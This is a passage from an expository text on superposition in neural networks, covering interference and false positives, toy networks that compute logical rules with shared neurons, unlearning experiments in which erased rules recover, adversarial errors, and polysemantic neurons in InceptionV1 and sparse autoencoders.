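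False positives are much rarer in wider layers. With 4,000 dimensions and 20 features on, the standard deviation is 0.07, and an absent feature passes the 0.5 threshold less than once in a trillion readings. A wide layer can therefore hold far more features than it has dimensions with almost no false positives, as long as few features are on at once.

Training could in principle find better directions than random ones, but it can lower the average squared overlap only slightly. For *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m* on the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap is therefore at least 0.0009, compared with 0.001 for random directions. Training has more freedom over which features overlap and with which sign, so it can put the large overlaps between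 features that seldom occur together, as it does with antipodal pairs.

### What better decoders can recover

The table assumes that each feature is read along the direction that stores it, but another direction may work better. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the direction that stores a feature from the direction that reads it. Interference depends on how much one feature's reading direction overlaps with the other features' storage directions. If a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), reading "cat" along (1, −0.75) gives the right strength whether or not "happy" is on. The earlier two-input example used the same numbers to correct one answer without damage. But when a network has more features than dimensions, not every feature can have a reading direction that avoids interference from all the others.

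Garg and colleagues calculated how wide a layer must be for one fixed set of reading directions to recover every feature to within an error ε, for every combination of up to *k* active features. In the worst combination, all the overlaps have the same sign and their errors add up, so keeping each overlap below ε/*k* keeps the total error within ε. Random overlaps in a layer of width *m* are about 1/√*m* in size, so a width of roughly *k*²/ε² times the logarithm of the number of features is enough. They also proved that other choices of storage and reading directions can't do much better, so the width must grow almost as fast as the square of *k*.

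For a million features with 20 on and an allowed error of 0.5, their proof needs about 100,000 dimensions for a 99% chance that random directions work. This is 100 times the width that gave 200 false positives on a typical input. Guaranteeing a correct answer for every possible combination of features takes many more dimensions than being right about most features most of the time.

They also showed that adding a bias and an activation function to each reading doesn't greatly reduce the required width, so the same limit applies to a linear probe with a threshold. For the antipodal pair, Shi and colleagues found that the best linear reading explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a ReLU reading explains nearly all of it when they are rare enough. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing. The ReLU result is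 consistent with the limit because the variance explained is averaged over inputs on which the two features seldom coincide, and the ReLU reading still fails whenever they do.

A decoder that considers all the features together can work with far less width than one that reads them one by one. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. One of its methods takes all the lists of feature strengths that would produce exactly the observed activations and picks the one with the smallest total strength. If the feature directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, this works for every combination of *k* active features when the width is some constant times *k* log(*d*/*k*), where *d* is the number of features. For 20 active features out of a million, *k* log(*d*/*k*) is about 216. A layer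 of 1,000 dimensions may therefore contain enough information to identify all 20, even though reading the features one by one gives 200 false positives.

A trained network probably doesn't perform such a search. Each toy network has only one weighted sum and one ReLU per feature, which Elhage and colleagues describe as much less powerful than compressed sensing algorithms. Several layers together might do more, but the toy results don't show that they do.

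### What it takes to compute with overlapping features

A network has to compute with its features as well as store them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute many logical ANDs at once, such as "has wheels and has windows", with both the inputs and the answers in superposition. Storing *N* features that are rarely on can take as few as about log *N* neurons, but computing *N* new ones takes at least about √(*N* log *N*) neurons. A network with *n* neurons can therefore compute at most *n*²/log *n* features, up to a constant factor.

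The lower limit on the network's size comes from counting the possible lists of ANDs. The same architecture must be able to compute any list, so its weights must specify which one. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 possible pairs, so an ordered list of 1,000 pairs takes about 19 bits per entry, or 19,000 bits. At 8 bits per weight, the network needs roughly 2,400 weights, about the number in a square matrix for 49 neurons. Adler and Shavit proved that a similar limit holds even if the network may give wrong answers on some inputs. A network built for only one list could be smaller than the limit if that list has a short description.

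They also constructed a network that comes close to the limit, with about √*N* log *N* neurons. It makes no errors if at most two inputs are on, and layers of this kind can be stacked without interference building up. Allowing *v* inputs to be on multiplies the network's size by a logarithmic factor and by about *v*2ᵛ, which is 8 for two inputs but about 21 million for twenty. A network can therefore use superposition without false positives, but this method of eliminating them becomes impractical when many features are on.

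Training can also find ways to suppress false positives. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature, using fewer neurons than it would need for a separate circuit per feature. In one arrangement they found, a neuron reads one feature with a weight of, say, 2 and another with a weight of −1/2, and passes its activation to the corresponding outputs with weights of 1/2 and 2. When the first feature is 1, the neuron correctly adds 1 to the first output but also adds 4 to the second. When the second feature is −1, it adds only 1/4 to the first output, so most of the interference falls on the second. Another neuron cancels this interference by strongly inhibiting the second output when the first feature is 1, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into 0.

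### Overlap between related concepts

Random directions are a reasonable model for unrelated features, but many concepts are related. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference. Incidental interference occurs between unrelated features that share dimensions to save room. Marine biology and abstract algebra could share dimensions this way, since few texts mention both. Structural interference occurs between concepts that share dimensions because of how they are related. The days of the week, for example, may share dimensions because they form a cycle.

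One illustration has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" point opposite ways along the remaining axis. The features of each game overlap with each other but not with those of the other game. The triangle reflects the rule that each hand sign beats one of the others and loses to the third. An engineer who forced all five directions to be independent would lose the information in this arrangement.

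Elhage and colleagues tested how the directions of features depend on whether the features occur together. When features tended to occur together, the toy networks put them at right angles if there was room, and otherwise side by side. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. The interference between opposite directions is negative, so the ReLU can remove it.

When a network stores related features in similar directions, false positives concentrate on inputs that resemble the concept, rather than spreading evenly over all absent features as in the random-direction calculation. Suppose "fur" and "ears" overlap by 0.6. A photograph that shows fur then gives "ears" a reading of 0.6, even if no ears are visible. This is a good guess for most animals but wrong for a fur coat. A test that uses only unrelated photographs as negative examples would miss these false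 positives.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026) argue in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that overlap alone is a poor measure of interference. They multiply the overlap between two features by how often both are on together and by the average product of their strengths when both are on. Suppose two features overlap by 0.5 but are on together in one input in 100,000, while two others overlap by 0.05 but are on together in one input in 100. If all strengths are 1, the second pair interferes 100 times as much by this measure. In sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160M, the more constrained designs mainly reduced overlap between features that were on together and left other overlaps in place.

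Their measure is suited to studying how features combine when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, but it can't count false positives because it ignores inputs on which only one of the two features is on. In the pentagon, A alone raises the reading of B to 0.309, yet the measured interference between A and B on that input is zero. Two concepts that never occur together can still set off each other's detectors if their directions have a positive overlap.

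### Does overlap cause adversarial errors?

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a network give the wrong answer. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a main cause. A network can learn biases that absorb ordinary interference, but only while the total interference stays within its usual range. An adversarial change can push many small contributions in the same direction, so that their total falls outside that range.

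Suppose 1,000 absent features in the layer with 1,000 dimensions each rise to a strength of 0.02. If their overlaps with a target feature have random signs, the target's reading typically moves by about 0.02. If the overlaps are all positive, the reading rises by about 0.5, which is enough to reach the detector's threshold. Ordinary inputs almost never activate a set of features whose overlaps are all positive, so testing on them would not reveal the problem.

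Elhage and colleagues tested toy networks with adversarial changes no larger than a tenth of the average input. Vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis, also using toy networks, found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and their own estimate of features per dimension.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), using classifiers that had to pass their information through a narrow layer. When they made this layer as wide as the number of classes, the class directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When correlations in the input data forced separately trained networks into similar arrangements, the share of attacks that worked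 on a second network rose from 5% to 98%. In image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the errors matched the pattern of interference between classes more closely as the layer became narrower. They concluded that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial errors in networks with a narrow layer, but left open whether it is necessary.

There are good reasons to doubt that superposition is what makes real networks vulnerable to small adversarial changes. If a neuron sums 1,000 inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in its output even if it detects only one feature, so this vulnerability doesn't require superposition. An influential rival explanation is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the right answer in ordinary data but that a small change can destroy. Elhage and colleagues called such theories compelling and were reluctant to say how much superposition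 contributes in practice.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered inputs as well as ordinary ones, reduces superposition in toy networks, but *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) found that it does so by making the networks drop features. In one experiment, 30 features had their strengths multiplied by 6 and another 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsities. However, the permitted change to each input was about 1 in size, several times the strength of a weak feature. The network may have dropped the weak features because the changes overwhelmed them, whether or not they overlapped with other features.

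Results from larger networks are mixed. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in image networks that were more robust, which would fit a decrease in superposition but could have other causes. According to Shi and colleagues, Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features in a different way and found that it can increase with adversarial training when the task is simple and the network has spare capacity. Both studies used indirect estimates, so neither can establish how much overlap contributes to adversarial errors in ordinary deep networks.

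### Applying the results to trained networks

Several other groups have reproduced the main experiments of Elhage and colleagues, though some details depend on the set-up. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that changing the activation function moved the boundary between storing features separately and storing them in superposition. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version with two features, one dimension and no bias. He found that when both features are common and important, the network can also give them the same direction, with a length of about 0.71. Either feature alone then makes both outputs 0.5, so the result is the same whichever one is present.

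Having more features than neurons doesn't guarantee that a network will store them in superposition, because the task matters as well. A toy network has to rebuild every feature in its input, while a language model can discard whatever doesn't help it predict text. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When the researchers penalised large errors more heavily, the network spread its errors over all 100. In one such network, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

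There is some evidence that language models resemble the toy networks. Many of their features must be very rare, since the models can produce facts about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens, and rarity makes superposition worthwhile. Shi and colleagues report a prediction by Liu and colleagues that a model's error should fall in inverse proportion to its width if interference between nearly random directions causes the error. In open language models, the error fell in inverse proportion to width to the power 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1. But this comparison treated each token as a feature and examined directions only in the output layer, and something else could cause a similar trend.

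We can't yet apply the false-positive table to a real model with any confidence, because we don't know how many features the model stores, how many are on at once or how strongly they overlap. The calculation also assumes that features are independent and equally strong, and that the reader handles each one separately. Real features vary in strength and occur in related groups, and later layers may correct some of the interference. A false positive in a language model could also have a cause unrelated to overlap, such as a probe trained on unrepresentative examples.

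## A sixteen-neuron network that learned eight logical rules: presence, absence and erasure

When researchers train a network on a logical formula, they know in advance every rule it has to learn. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on such formulas and worked out from the weights how each network stored its rules. They call this combinatorial interpretability because it relies mainly on the pattern of positive and negative weights and much less on their exact sizes. Their simplest example has sixteen inputs, sixteen hidden neurons and eight rules.

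### Eight pairs of inputs

Each input is either on (1) or off (0). The researchers numbered the inputs from 0 to 15 and paired them at random (3 with 11, 9 with 13, 0 with 4, and so on). The network had to answer yes if both inputs in at least one pair were on, and no otherwise. Each pair is a separate rule, and the answer is yes whichever rule is satisfied.

They trained the network on 30,000 random examples, each with two to six inputs on, and made yes and no examples equally likely. Training went through the whole set 2,000 times. The hidden neurons are ReLU neurons with biases. The output neuron multiplies each hidden activation by an output weight and adds up the results to get a score. The sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability of yes, which is 0.5 for a score of 0 and rises with the score.

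The trained weights look random at first. Adler and colleagues put the weights for each pair's two inputs side by side and set aside the neurons with negative output weights. In the remaining neurons, the two inputs of a pair had almost identical weights. A pair's code is the set of these neurons to which both of its inputs have positive weights. The code for inputs 3 and 11 is neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the code for inputs 9 and 13 is neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. The codes overlap, so many neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 4, for example, responds to four pairs.

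Neuron 4 alone can't distinguish a true pair from a false one. It responds to inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different pairs, in much the same way as it does to inputs 3 and 11, which are a true pair. But inputs 3 and 11 share six code neurons, while inputs 3 and 4 share only two, neurons 0 and 4.

For simplicity, suppose that every positive weight into a code neuron is 1 instead of its trained value, and that each code neuron has a bias of −1 and an output weight of 1. When inputs 3 and 11 are on, each of their six neurons has an activation of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the score is 6 and the probability of yes is 99.8%. When inputs 3 and 4 are on, only neurons 0 and 4 are active, because the bias cancels a single positive weight. The score is then only 2, but that still gives a probability of 88%, which is a false positive.

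Neuron 3, which has a negative output weight, helps the trained network prevent this error. Its weights from inputs 3 and 4 are positive, and its weight from input 11 is negative. Suppose these weights are 1, 1 and −1, the bias is 0 and the output weight is −2. Inputs 3 and 4 together give the neuron an activation of 2, which adds −4 to the score. The score drops from 2 to −2, and the probability of yes drops to 12%. Inputs 3 and 11 cancel each other at this neuron, so their score stays at 6.

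Adler and colleagues could also recover the whole formula from the first layer's weights. They ignored the signs and matched each input with the one whose weights correlated most closely with its own. When a network had seen enough examples to perform well, this method almost always found every pair. In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues could not rule out a hidden code of this kind. Here a researcher can read each rule's code, even though the rules share neurons. But the method depends on knowing beforehand that every rule is a pair of inputs, and nobody has comparable knowledge about a language model.

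### How the network encodes an incomplete pair

Adler and colleagues call neurons with positive output weights positive witnesses, because their activity is evidence that the answer is yes. Neurons with negative output weights are negative witnesses. In the sixteen-neuron network, the negative witnesses mostly detect an input that is on without its partner. For example, a neuron with a weight of 1 from input 3 and −1 from input 11 is active when only input 3 is on, and inactive when both are on. A second neuron with the signs reversed can detect input 11 without input 3.

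The network therefore encodes absence separately from presence. When a pair is incomplete, its positive witnesses are less active, but other neurons become more active. These other neurons respond when only half of a pair is on, so an input with nothing on would give them little to detect.

The network's design made some negative evidence necessary. Activations can't be negative and this output neuron has no bias, so the score can fall below 0, and the probability of yes below 0.5, only when a neuron with a negative output weight is active. One such neuron that was always on would have been enough, but training produced detectors for particular broken pairs instead.

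Adler and colleagues also trained larger networks whose output neuron did have a bias, and about half of the hidden neurons still became negative witnesses. These networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and each rule required four inputs to be on. In the "no" examples, three of a rule's four inputs were on, so the networks had to distinguish complete rules from near misses. A typical negative witness has weights like −1, −1, −1 and 2 from the four inputs of a rule, and a bias of 1. When all four are on, the total is 0 and the neuron is inactive. If one of the first three inputs is off, the total is 1 and the neuron lowers the score. If only the fourth is off, the total is −2 and the neuron stays inactive, so another neuron has to detect that case.

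The proportion of negative witnesses depends on the mix of training examples. In ordinary gradient descent, each example changes an output weight by

step size × (correct answer − predicted probability) × neuron's activation

Because the activation is never negative and the prediction is always between 0 (the correct answer for a no example) and 1 (the correct answer for a yes example), yes examples never lower an output weight and no examples never raise one. With equal numbers of yes and no examples, about half of the neurons became negative witnesses. Adler and colleagues briefly report that very few did in other experiments, where 90% of the examples were yes. They don't claim to understand the relationship fully, but it suggests that how much of a detector encodes absence depends on the proportion of no examples in the training data.

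The negative witnesses seem important for accuracy in the four-input task. In a network with 32 hidden neurons and four rules, the positive codes had formed by about the second pass through the training data, when the error was still around 55%. The error disappeared only later, as the negative witnesses changed from a cruder pattern to the one with three negative weights and one positive.

In another task, the network had to detect whether four consecutive inputs in a row of 128 were on. Adler and colleagues wrote a decoder that used only the positive codes. It had a false positive rate of 6.8% and a miss rate of 7.7%, compared with 0.7% and 1.7% for the whole network. The researchers devised the decoder's threshold themselves, so the negative witnesses may not account for the whole difference.

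Networks may also have more negative witnesses than they need. When Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 hidden neurons to compute several formulas at once, only 12 neurons were negative witnesses with two formulas, and three or four with three formulas. They took this as evidence that networks with one output use too many neurons for negative evidence. However, a neuron counted as negative only if its weights to all the outputs were negative. If each output weight were equally likely to be positive or negative, eight neurons would count as negative with two formulas and four with three, so the drop may partly result from how negative neurons were counted.

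A different formula produced a network that worked almost entirely by detecting absence. The answer was yes only if every one of eight pairs had at least one input on. Most of the hidden neurons became negative witnesses, with codes for pairs in which both inputs were off, although Adler and colleagues had expected them to detect pairs with an input on. A neuron can detect a pair that is off by subtracting both inputs from a bias of 1, which leaves it active only if both are off. One such pair is enough to answer no, while answering yes requires checking all eight.

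### Why rules share neurons when there is room to spare

The network has sixteen neurons, twice as many as it would need to compute each of the eight rules with a separate neuron. A shortage of neurons therefore can't explain why rules share them. The shared neurons are polysemantic without superposition, at least if we count the eight rules as the features that the hidden layer computes.

Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds shared codes because far more solutions use them than use separate neurons. Gradient descent makes small improvements until no small step helps, so it can stop at a local minimum, a solution that no small step improves but that isn't the best overall. If most solutions within reach use shared codes, training will probably end at one of those and be unable to move to one with separate neurons.

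By a rough count, there are far more ways for the rules to share neurons than for each rule to have its own. There are about 519 million ways to assign eight rules to eight different neurons out of sixteen. If each rule instead gets any set of five neurons as its code, there are about 10²⁹ ways, and all of them involve sharing, since eight codes of five neurons need 40 places but only sixteen exist. Many of these arrangements would fail because two codes overlap too much, but even if only one in a trillion worked, those would still be a large majority of the workable solutions. We can't tell from this count which solutions training can reach, and Adler and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

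Lecomte et al. describe another way sharing can begin in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Before training, the random weights make one neuron respond slightly more than the others to each feature. Training then strengthens this response. If the same neuron responds most to two features, it can end up representing both while other neurons go unused. Eight features form 28 pairs, and with sixteen neurons each pair has a one-in-sixteen chance of starting on the same neuron, so an average of 1.75 pairs would do so.

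This explains how one neuron can come to serve two features, but not why a rule's code spreads over four, five or six neurons. Sharing was also unusually easy in the toy network behind the idea, because only one feature was ever on at a time, so two features could use the same neuron with weights of opposite sign and never interfere. In the sixteen-neuron network, several inputs are on together, and the negative witnesses have to cancel the false signals that sharing produces.

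*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) also supports the local-minimum hypothesis. Newgas trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with a separate output for each of the 4,950 pairs. Usually three inputs were on at a time. Every hidden neuron contributed to every output, even in a network with 4,950 hidden neurons, which could have computed every answer perfectly by using one neuron per pair.

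In these networks, each weight from an input to a neuron takes one of roughly two values, such as 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, which respond as follows if the bias is 0.05 and the other inputs are off:

| Weights from the two inputs | Neither on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
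| First positive, second negative | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| First negative, second positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compute AND, the output layer adds the first and last rows, subtracts the middle two and multiplies by 4. This gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 in the other three cases. A different combination of the same rows can give "first on and second off", so the hidden layer contains information about absence even if no output uses it. Other inputs that are on add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group.

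Newgas calculated that this arrangement should have a lower error than an earlier hand-built design in which each neuron reads only a few inputs. But its error can't be lower than that of a network with a perfect neuron for each pair, so something in training must have kept the network from reaching that solution. It may have got stuck in a local minimum, and the weight decay Newgas used may have favoured spreading each computation over many small weights.

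### Adding rules until the network fails

For rules with four inputs, networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons began to make training errors when the number of rules reached the number of hidden neurons. Adler and colleagues explain this by counting how often a rule has a complete code neuron, meaning a positive witness with positive weights from all four of the rule's inputs.

About half of the neurons are positive witnesses, and about half of the weights into each one are positive. If all of them were positive, the neuron would respond equally to four inputs from one rule and four inputs from different rules. With 32 inputs, each positive witness has about 16 positive weights, enough for four complete codes if the codes don't overlap. A network with 32 hidden neurons has 16 positive witnesses and so has room for 64 complete codes. If it has to learn 32 rules, each rule can have two complete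 code neurons, and the trained networks averaged almost exactly two. With 64 rules, each rule can have only one.

Errors began when the average fell below a threshold between 1.5 and 2. As more rules were added, some had no complete code neuron at all, and the number of such rules rose roughly in line with the error. Adler and colleagues found no sign that overlap between the codes prevented learning, or that the networks used another method when codes no longer fitted. Networks can learn far more rules with two inputs, because more of the codes for those rules can overlap.

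*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that a network can fail for lack of neurons even when it has enough weights. The researchers trained a network with eight hidden neurons on eight rules of four inputs, and it reached 78.7% accuracy. They then split each neuron into two, gave each half different inputs and continued training, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept each rule's inputs together and to 88.7% when they split the inputs at random.

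A random split reduces collisions between rules. For one neuron to read all the inputs of two rules, all eight inputs must end up in the same half. The probability is 1/256 for each half, and there are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to 1/128 of its previous value. But a random split also breaks up the codes that the network needs. The four inputs of any one rule stay together in only one neuron out of eight, which helps explain why the informed split worked better.

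Kong and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced interference. Their experiment can't fully distinguish this explanation from Adler and colleagues', because dividing the neurons also creates more places for complete codes. Under either explanation, an engineer could use the informed split only after finding out which inputs belonged to which rule.

When a network has to identify which items are present, overlapping codes can make it report an item that is absent. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, trained a network to take in a few tokens from a large vocabulary and give exactly those tokens equal probability. The network learned a code for each token, consisting of a small set of neurons. Its hidden layer marks every neuron in the codes of the tokens present. A token then counts as present if its whole code is marked, even if the marks came from other tokens.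 Computer scientists use a similar scheme, called a Bloom filter, to store sets compactly. It never misses an item that is in the set, but occasionally reports one that isn't.

The sixteen-neuron network comes close to such an error. If the pairs 3–11 and 9–13 are both complete and all their code neurons are active, the active neurons include four of the five in the code for inputs 5 and 12 (6, 8, 10 and 15, but not 9). Confusing these pairs would do no harm in this network, because the correct answer is yes if any pair is complete. It would mislead someone using the same neurons to find out which rule had been satisfied.

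### Erasing one rule

A rule can't be deleted from the sixteen-neuron network just by switching off the neurons it uses, because other rules use them too. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested three less direct methods on networks of this kind. The networks had learned four to eight rules, each with four to eight inputs. The researchers erased one rule, or two in some runs, and tried to preserve the rest.

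The first method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the error on examples of the unwanted rule. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to recognise the unwanted rule even better, records how the weights changed, and moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The third method, distillation, trains a new network from random weights to imitate the original network's outputs on examples that leave out the unwanted rule.

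Kodama and colleagues used one formula to choose settings that reduced recognition of the target rule to zero while preserving the others as well as possible. After erasing the rule, they retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the training data), using examples of the erased rule, of the other rules or of all the rules. They counted the rule as recovered when a network recognised 80% of the examples that satisfied it. The table gives the median number of epochs to recovery among the runs that recovered, for formulas in which no two rules shared an input.

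| Method | Trained on the erased rule | Trained on the other rules | Trained on all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 37 epochs (54% never recovered) | 9 epochs |
| Task vector | 10 epochs | 14 epochs (17% never recovered) | 10 epochs |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | Never recovered | Never recovered |

Every network relearned the rule when it trained on that rule alone. Edited networks often regained it even from examples of other rules, which suggests that editing had suppressed the rule without removing it.

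The weights support this interpretation. Kodama and colleagues measured the cosine distance between each rule's weights before and after erasure, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. After gradient ascent, the distance was 0.000 for the positive neurons and 0.002 for the negative ones. The task-vector distances were also small, at 0.004 and 0.017. After distillation, both distances were about 1.

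A small change in weights can disable a rule. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 from each of four inputs and a bias of −3, so that its activation is 1 when all four are on. If an editor lowers each weight to 0.75, the sum is 3 − 3 = 0 and the neuron no longer responds. The cosine distance between the old and new weights is 0 because their direction hasn't changed, and any later training that raises the weights slightly brings the rule back.

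The distance of 1 after distillation is weaker evidence than it looks that the distilled network lacked the rule. That network started from different random weights, so there was no reason to expect its fifth neuron, for example, to resemble the old network's fifth neuron. Two networks that had both learned the complete formula could be just as far apart. Training on the other rules never restored the rule, which is better evidence that the distilled network lacked it.

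One complication with this evidence is that the distilled networks also failed to learn the erased rule from a mixture of all the rules, although the mixture included examples of it. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new codes for the other rules left no easy way to add another. The retraining may also have been too gentle, since its learning rate (step size) was 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for distillation. The distilled networks may therefore have been slow to learn anything new under these conditions, in addition to having no trace of the old rule.

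Recovery was more common when rules shared inputs. In those cases, 83% of the networks edited by gradient ascent regained the erased rule from the others, as did every network edited by the task-vector method. Even 6% of the distilled networks regained it, but only at the very end of the 60 epochs. Learning one rule can help with another that shares inputs with it, so recovery in these cases doesn't always require a hidden remnant of the erased rule.

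Kodama and colleagues tested two explanations for recovery in the edited networks. Small random-like changes might have been enough to undo a shallow erasure, or retraining might have pushed the weights back towards their original values. They calculated what fraction of each weight change during retraining was parallel to the change made by erasure. A random change would give about 0.4 for a rule with four inputs and 0.3 for one with eight. For the task-vector method, the averages were above 0.9 in every condition, and most were close to 1. The results for gradient ascent varied more but were usually high too. The researchers concluded that random drift was a poor explanation and that retraining tended to restore the original encoding.

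The symmetry of the task may account for part of this result. Every example of the erased rule has all of that rule's inputs on, so gradient ascent pushes all their weights to a given neuron by the same amount. In later training on other rules, those inputs are on about equally often as distractions, and their weights again tend to change by similar amounts. So the two changes can be parallel even if the second doesn't depend on any memory of the erased rule. The recovery tables also leave out false positives. A network that simply answered yes more often would recognise more examples of the erased rule and could count as having recovered it.

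These experiments don't support the simple claim that removing one thing a network has learned must damage the rest. Editing could suppress a rule while the network still recognised the others, and distillation produced a network that had never learned the rule. The difficulty was making an edit last. Distillation avoided that problem here, but it required training a new network on examples of everything worth keeping. For a large language model, that could take far more computation than an edit.

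### Do small networks compute in superposition at all?

The sixteen-neuron network shows how codes can share neurons, but it computes fewer rules than it has neurons. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that their networks for four-input rules don't really achieve superposition either, since errors begin when the number of rules reaches the number of neurons. Adler and Shavit had proved that hand-built networks can compute more rules than they have neurons, but their proof leaves open whether ordinary training finds such solutions.

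For a time, a toy network from Dan Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to provide an example. It had 50 neurons and appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, with a lower error than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the others. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a side effect of a direct path from input to output that bypassed the neurons. The path leaked a little of each input into the outputs for other inputs, so the neurons could reduce the total error by correcting the leak as well as by computing ReLUs.

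When Bhagat and colleagues removed the leak, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the leak also lost its advantage as soon as they trained it further without the leak. The advantage grew with the size of the leak, up to a limit, as one would expect if the neurons were mainly correcting the leak.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the direct path from the same design. Their network spread its errors over all 100 inputs when it was trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalises large errors more heavily. Its fourth-power error was about 26 times lower than that of the best alternative they tested in which inputs didn't share neurons.

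They also tested whether the codes identified the inputs. They took the activations that one input produced and moved them to the code neurons of another input whose code had the same length. The strongest output was then always the one for the second input, so the answer depended on which neurons were active rather than on their exact activations. The network limited interference by making all its outputs too small, at about 81% of the correct value. Whether a small network computes in superposition can therefore depend on which errors its training penalises, and a language model's training differs from both versions of this task.

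All the networks in these experiments have a single hidden layer, and most receive each input separately. In a language model, layers receive features that earlier layers have mixed together. Adler and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem by scrambling the inputs with a fixed matrix before feeding them to the network. The codes were no longer visible in the raw weights, but they reappeared when the researchers multiplied those weights by the same matrix. No one knows the equivalent matrix for a network's deeper layers. The researchers have proposed a way to estimate it but don't yet have a reliable method.

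## The neurons of InceptionV1 and of large language models: how much do they mix concepts?

For a network trained on photographs or ordinary text, nobody has a list of rules to check the neurons against, so researchers have to judge whether the things that activate a neuron are related. The standard examples of neurons that mix unrelated concepts came from InceptionV1, a Google image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In October 2026, one of the researchers who published those examples withdrew them.

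### Cats, cars and dogs

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described neuron 55 in layer 4e, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Their evidence included feature visualization, in which a program repeatedly alters an image to raise one neuron's activation. For this neuron, the program produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron was polysemantic and rejected the idea that it was responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

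The researchers also traced how the network represents cars from one layer to the next. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. They found no pure car neuron in the next layer, where the car neuron instead fed several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it let the network use fewer neurons, since a later layer could still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appeared together.

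For this to work, a later neuron has to detect the car from the activations of the dog neurons. Suppose a car raises four dog neurons to 0.5 each, while a dog raises just one of them to 1. A ReLU neuron that adds up all four and subtracts 1.5 outputs 0.5 for a car and 0 for a dog, so it can detect cars. But it would also output 0.5 for a photograph of two dogs that each raise a different neuron.

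Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" such a network into one with a separate neuron for each feature.

### The record of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders became the main attempt to separate the concepts that neurons mix. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) started from the view that the neuron isn't a natural unit for people to understand, and trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model. A rater scored how well the activations of neurons and autoencoder features could be explained, from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

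Later work found several faults in the method, including absorption, which results from the penalty on using many directions at once. Suppose a model represents the word "short" by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word's meaning. An autoencoder that uses both directions has a total activation of 2. If it instead learns one direction for the whole word, halfway between the two, it gets the same reconstruction with an activation of 1.41 and incurs a smaller penalty. Its "starts with S" feature then stays off for "short". A detector based on this feature would miss particular words, and deleting the feature would leave the behaviour in place for those words.

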